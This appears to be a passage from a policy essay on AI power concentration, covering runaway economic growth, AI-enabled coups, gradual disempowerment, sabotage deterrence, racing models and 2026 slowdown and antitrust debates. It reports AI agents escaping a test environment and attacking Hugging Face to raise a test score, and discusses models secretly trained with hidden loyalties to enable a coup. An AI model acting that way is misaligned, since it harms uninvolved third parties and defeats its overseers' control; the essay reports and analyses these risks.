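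If the country grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about five years. But these results depend on everyone else continuing to grow by only 3 percent, as if they had no access to the new technology:

| Leader's annual growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 |
| 10% | 8% | 60 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 |

Tom Davidson makes a stronger version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, a large economy doesn't grow faster just because it is large. If AI and robots could do all the work, however, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, and the gap would widen even if both had the same technology. Davidson acknowledges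 that most economists don't expect AI to raise growth this much.

Trade makes it harder for a country to win this way. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and the other 75 percent traded freely, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or group of allies therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25 percent, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

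No country could easily cut itself off from trade, though. America would have to learn to build ASML's machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson suggests that a leader might accept the loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

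Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. AI can design a robot, but people need factories, materials and workers to build it, and most of these are outside the United States. Competing American companies would want to sell their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then have the robots and could use them to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it would most likely do so together with its allies, extending the existing export controls on chips so that the group could outgrow authoritarian countries. That would exclude China but share the gains among many democracies.

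A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying once AIs do the research, because no employees would know the secrets and be able to sell them or take them to a competitor. This is a good argument about methods that stay inside a data center, but it applies less to products on sale, since a buyer can take a robot apart or distil a model. A developer that stopped selling its best models would keep more secrets but lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

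One company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a developer with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To overtake it, the company's capital would have to double nine times, reaching $512 trillion. If competitors needed nine months to break the monopoly, the company's capital would have to double every month. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reached human level, but he later came to think that faster doubling was more plausible after a software explosion. The company would also need its government to let it become the world's greatest industrial power.

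A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage even after its rivals had caught up technologically. It is unclear whether one country could take nearly all of these resources or whether others would get shares in proportion to their economies. This is the most speculative part of the argument, but without some such way to secure its lead, a country's economic dominance might not last.

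### A coup without soldiers

A country could also gain power over the world while most of its own people lost power at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that did these jobs could be completely obedient to one person.

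A head of state might order the armed forces to adopt such systems openly, in the name of efficiency. The executives of an AI company could instead train a model to serve them secretly, then sell it to the army. A small group might also have exclusive access to a model far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons. All three become easier if one developer is far ahead, because the government then has no equally good system to check that developer's models or defend against them.

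Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several parts of government access to the strongest systems. But training a model to refuse orders gives its developer some power over the government, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. If the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in that case stands, a developer might lose military contracts by adding a safeguard against illegal orders. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the safeguard in every military system.

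A coup would also make it easier for one country to outgrow the rest. Competing companies and voters who value free trade would normally resist a government that blocked profitable exports, but rulers who had automated the government and much of the economy could ignore them.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps human staff may lose customers to a cheaper competitor, and a government that slows automation may fear falling behind another country.

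Each loss can also make the next harder to resist. Workers who can't threaten to strike have less influence over their government, which may then do less to protect their incomes. People who own AI companies would gain power at first, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that even they could lose control if competition forced them to leave more decisions to AI.

States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because they can pay for an army without taxing most of their citizens, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in democracies also keep a great deal of political influence because they vote, even though few of them work. Economic usefulness is not the only source of political power. It would be more worrying if AI also weakened the institutions that protect voting, for example by replacing the officials and soldiers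 who might refuse an order to ignore an election.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a software explosion or a single leader. It could happen in a market with ten equally capable developers, so competition between companies offers little protection against it.

### Would rivals act first?

All these scenarios give other countries a reason to intervene before it is too late. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence based on this incentive, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then openly attack computers or power supplies, and finally bomb data centers. Because each state would expect this,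 none would try to monopolize superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already close to the current situation, since large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend. They recommend making it more stable. Governments could tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

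In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate afterwards, but to stop a rival's AI project it has to rely on a forecast and sabotage the project before it succeeds. Acting too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while waiting may give the rival time to build AI good enough to stop the sabotage.

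Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on this lack of information. METR's experience at Anthropic strengthens the objection. Its staff had 11 weeks of access that no foreign intelligence service could expect, and still thought the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Satellites can count the cooling units on a data center, but a software explosion could happen inside without any visible change. Eth and Davidson make the same point about compute-based regulation, which would quickly become outdated if software improved fast enough on existing chips.

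Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer with copies of its weights elsewhere could resume work in another data center, and the American developers have many data centers. Destroying enough of them to cause a long delay would require a large attack on a nuclear power. China would be the more likely attacker while the United States leads, and it would have to decide whether a few months' delay was worth that risk.

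Defenders of the idea can answer that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government may hold back if it sees even a modest chance of losing data centers worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That seems reasonable for an open national project to achieve dominance. The threat is less likely to restrain companies that improve their models a little every month and never announce that they are seeking dominance.

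The threat of sabotage could backfire, because a leader that expected an attack would have reason to hide its progress, protect its data centers and try to finish sooner. The United States and China have agreed on an AI incident channel, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect its strongest internal models. Without inspections, a rival might attack a leader that was only slightly ahead, or fail to notice one whose lead was growing.

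## Should frontier AI be in fewer hands or more?

If only a few companies can build frontier models, regulators have fewer companies to inspect, the companies can more easily agree to slow down, and thieves have fewer sets of weights to steal. But each company also has more power over its customers and its government. With more developers, customers can leave, and rivals have the skill and motive to expose one another's failures. But developers may cut corners to get ahead, and each additional one adds risk. If five projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23 percent.

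### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

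A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

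s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60 percent. If there were only two teams, both would take every precaution. Halving the enmity among five teams would reduce the risk to 20 percent.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

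| What teams know | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Adding teams makes a close rival more likely, which leaves the leader less room for caution. When teams know only their own capability, the weakest take the most risks. A weak team rarely wins in a large field, so five teams can be safer than two if capability matters enough in deciding who wins.

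Frontier developers can follow one another's progress through benchmarks, so their situation is probably closest to the bottom row. This result is a problem for people who want more transparency, but the model covers only information about capability. Knowing that a rival is taking precautions could make a developer more willing to take them too.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that one team wins the race outright. In today's market, the second company can still earn billions, and followers usually catch up within months. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some customers pay for reliability, and it leaves out regulators and courts. It counts a safe AI as a success however much power its owner gains. A single team in the model would take every precaution because it would have no rivals, but the model can't show whether that safety is worth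 the danger of a monopoly.

In a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, two players can each pause or race. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Agreement also becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows, so a deal is least likely if, as Trump claims, "whoever wins AI, wins."

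### One Western project or several?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. At the limit, all Western frontier developers would combine into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine that idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI roughly as capable as humans across most tasks.

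They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could restrain separate companies too, and competitors sometimes try to look more responsible than one another. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in the same practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its own standards are still inadequate.

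The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Pooling compute could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before building a dangerous system. But China might pool its compute in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. A single project could also have better security, but spies would have more reason to attack it.

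Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising advanced AI development in one Western project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, and there would be no other Western developer to detect a hidden loyalty in the project's models. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but it could later drop them. Separate companies have to sell good products to survive, so customers' access depends less on anyone keeping a promise.

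They stress that they could easily be wrong. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many others in the field give. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could reasonably accept much more concentrated power in return for a better chance of slowing down.

Some arrangements fall between one project and several. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that only pre-trains and tests models, while private companies adapt them and sell access. If development stayed with separate companies, the leader could be required to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, buyers would never be more than about a year behind. But selling the weights would give thieves more copies to target.

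*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot project, then grow and absorb other frontier projects. An international agency would monitor each country's regulation, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

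Belfield's plan relies on the concentration of the chip industry. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. The chokepoints that governments use against each other could therefore help them enforce an agreement. The plan can work only while AI progress depends mainly on large amounts of compute. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if AI is already speeding up its own development.

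Including allies would make such a project more legitimate, but they could restrain it only if they controlled something it needed. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models and refused to exempt Britain. Allies would have more protection if some of the project's data centers were on their territory and training runs required their consent.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

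In January 2026, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both said they would prefer slower progress but couldn't achieve it alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training, and Sam Altman said the industry might have to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

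Two open letters followed within a week. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes the first, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open-weight models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic didn't sign. It said it had never advocated banning open weights, but wanted a crackdown on distillation "on an industrial scale".

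The signatories' interests help explain what the letter leaves out. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out those chips. Publishing more weights would spread models without weakening these companies' control of compute.

Employees of frontier developers signed the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed this letter as well. The two positions are compatible, because a government could limit how fast the best models improve while letting companies publish weaker ones.

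Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on progress. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

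Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, turned to legislation. Its proposals include risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. But *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days.

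Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies making small custom models can't. In an earlier post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly that could slow down without anyone's permission.

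The companies do have a financial motive for a joint slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that it would let them spend less without fear of losing their lead. Anthropic could have eliminated its operating loss in the first half of 2026 by spending 12 percent less on compute for training, research and internal use. Such a cut would carry much less risk of falling behind if its competitors had agreed to slow down too.

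Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts automatically condemn a plain agreement among competitors to limit output, even if safety is the motive. Courts are more lenient if companies invest in safety research together but set their own development schedules. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned it. A law that ordered each developer to wait 90 days would not need a waiver, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

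Sacks suggests that the leaders slow down, but he underestimates how much they would lose by doing so. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited alone could also lose customers to a less cautious one. Sacks replies that customers and lawsuits already punish unsafe products. But OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them. Lawsuits can compensate such victims only after the damage, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

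Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes between promises that bind only the company making them and demands that also bind its competitors. Letting evaluators into Anthropic burdens the company, so it is better evidence of sincerity than calling for limits on all companies. Some critics of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also want regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the winning company decide how to restrain that competition.

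Whether the charge is true depends on the details of the rules:

| Design choice | Would favour the leaders | Would make capture less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer, whatever its size | Only developers of the most capable models |
| Who chooses and pays evaluators | The developer | A regulator, using fees from developers |
| Number of qualified evaluators | A few, with long queues | Enough to meet deadlines |
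| Who sets the pace | The leading companies, in private | Congress or a regulator, in public |
| Legal liability | Compliance protects a company from lawsuits | Victims can still sue |
| Open-weight models | A ban on all of them | Limits based on tested dangers |

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, does fairly well on the first point. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by licensed organisations. Smaller "large developers" would have annual audits. A typical start-up would avoid the heaviest costs, contrary to Sacks' general argument. But because of the revenue test, a developer that sold almost nothing could spend $30 billion on a dangerous internal model and still escape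 continuous assessment.

A more serious problem is that evaluators may not be independent of the companies they evaluate. The American Conservative points out that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, but they work for the regulator.

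Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable for harm and states to be free to pass stricter laws. But Anthropic drafted a bill that would have overridden some state laws, which Zvi criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic said it would revise the provision on state laws.

A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models could help the leader's competitors, who could keep working while the leader waited. A 90-day wait would set the leader back by less than three months, because its researchers could still use the previous model, but repeated waits could use up much of the American lead over China, which may be only six or seven months. Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips and distillation in response, though these would also make China less likely to agree.

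### What each remedy can reach

Governments can also spread power without deciding how many frontier developers there should be. The available measures affect different parts of the AI stack:

| Remedy | Where it works | What it could change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Any layer | Stop leaders from buying challengers | Companies that grew by themselves |
| Easy switching | Cloud and applications | Let customers move their data and agents | The cost of training a model |
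| Public compute | Cloud | Give researchers and start-ups chips | Dependence on chipmakers |
| Government procurement | Models and applications | Support several suppliers | Most private customers |
| Open weights | Models | Let others run and examine a model | The hardware it needs |
| Outside audits | Models, including internal ones | Reveal dangers and broken promises | Who owns the models |
| Shared ownership | Profits at any layer | Spread the income from AI | Company decisions, if the shares have no votes |

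Merger control would be powerful against the most obvious way of reducing the number of developers. Using Counterpoint's revenue shares for early 2026, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise the HHI by:

2 × 31.4 × 29 ≈ 1,821 points

The new total would be about 3,900. Both figures are far above the levels at which American agencies presume harm, so Congress would probably need to create an exception for a single national project. Merger control is weaker against deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology, unless regulators treat these deals as acquisitions.

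Rules for easy switching matter most for personal agents. Users should be able to transfer the record of their preferences to a new agent and reconnect their accounts. This could stop Google or Microsoft from using a popular phone or office program to control the agent market. Transfers would also require strict security, since they could give a criminal access to someone's bank account and email.

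Public compute is expensive at frontier scale. A government that rented 100,000 H100 chips at $3 an hour would spend about $2.6 billion a year and get less than 6 percent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That would be plenty for universities and independent evaluators to test models, but not enough for a start-up to overtake OpenAI. The government would also be buying from the same chip industry as everyone else.

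Government procurement has a similar limit. The Pentagon's contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, so government orders can help a small developer more than they can discipline a large one. Agencies could still protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready and testing whether their software works with that supplier's models.

Open weights do more to spread existing capabilities, including dangerous ones. The best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Regulators could require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights, and delay only the models that fail. Competition and open weights don't reach models that developers keep internal, so audits are the better tool for those. Audits work only if evaluators have enough access and someone acts on their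 findings. Zvi reports that developers have given embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Shared ownership is the most direct way to distribute AI profits more widely. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. This would not necessarily give the public any control. Google and Amazon, for example, own large stakes in Anthropic but have almost no votes. The fund might also wait years for dividends. Buying shares in chipmakers and cloud companies as well would protect it if competition kept AI developers' profits low.

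### Why antitrust can't reach the chokepoints

Antitrust law punishes companies for colluding or unfairly excluding rivals, but it generally allows a monopoly that comes from making a better product, such as ASML's. Even if a court could break up ASML, neither part could make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on its own, because each would still need the other's engineers and components.

American antitrust law can do little about China's hold on gallium and rare earths, because Chinese government officials decide who gets an export licence. American courts are reluctant to judge a foreign state's official acts on its own territory, and they have no practical way to make Beijing issue a licence. In 2021, a federal appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. An antitrust lawsuit also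 can't force Nvidia to sell Chinese developers the chips that American law forbids it to export.

Governments have to deal with these chokepoints through trade agreements, stockpiles and new suppliers. Breaking up the American frontier developers would not ease the chokepoints, and could leave more companies competing for chips from the same factories in Taiwan.
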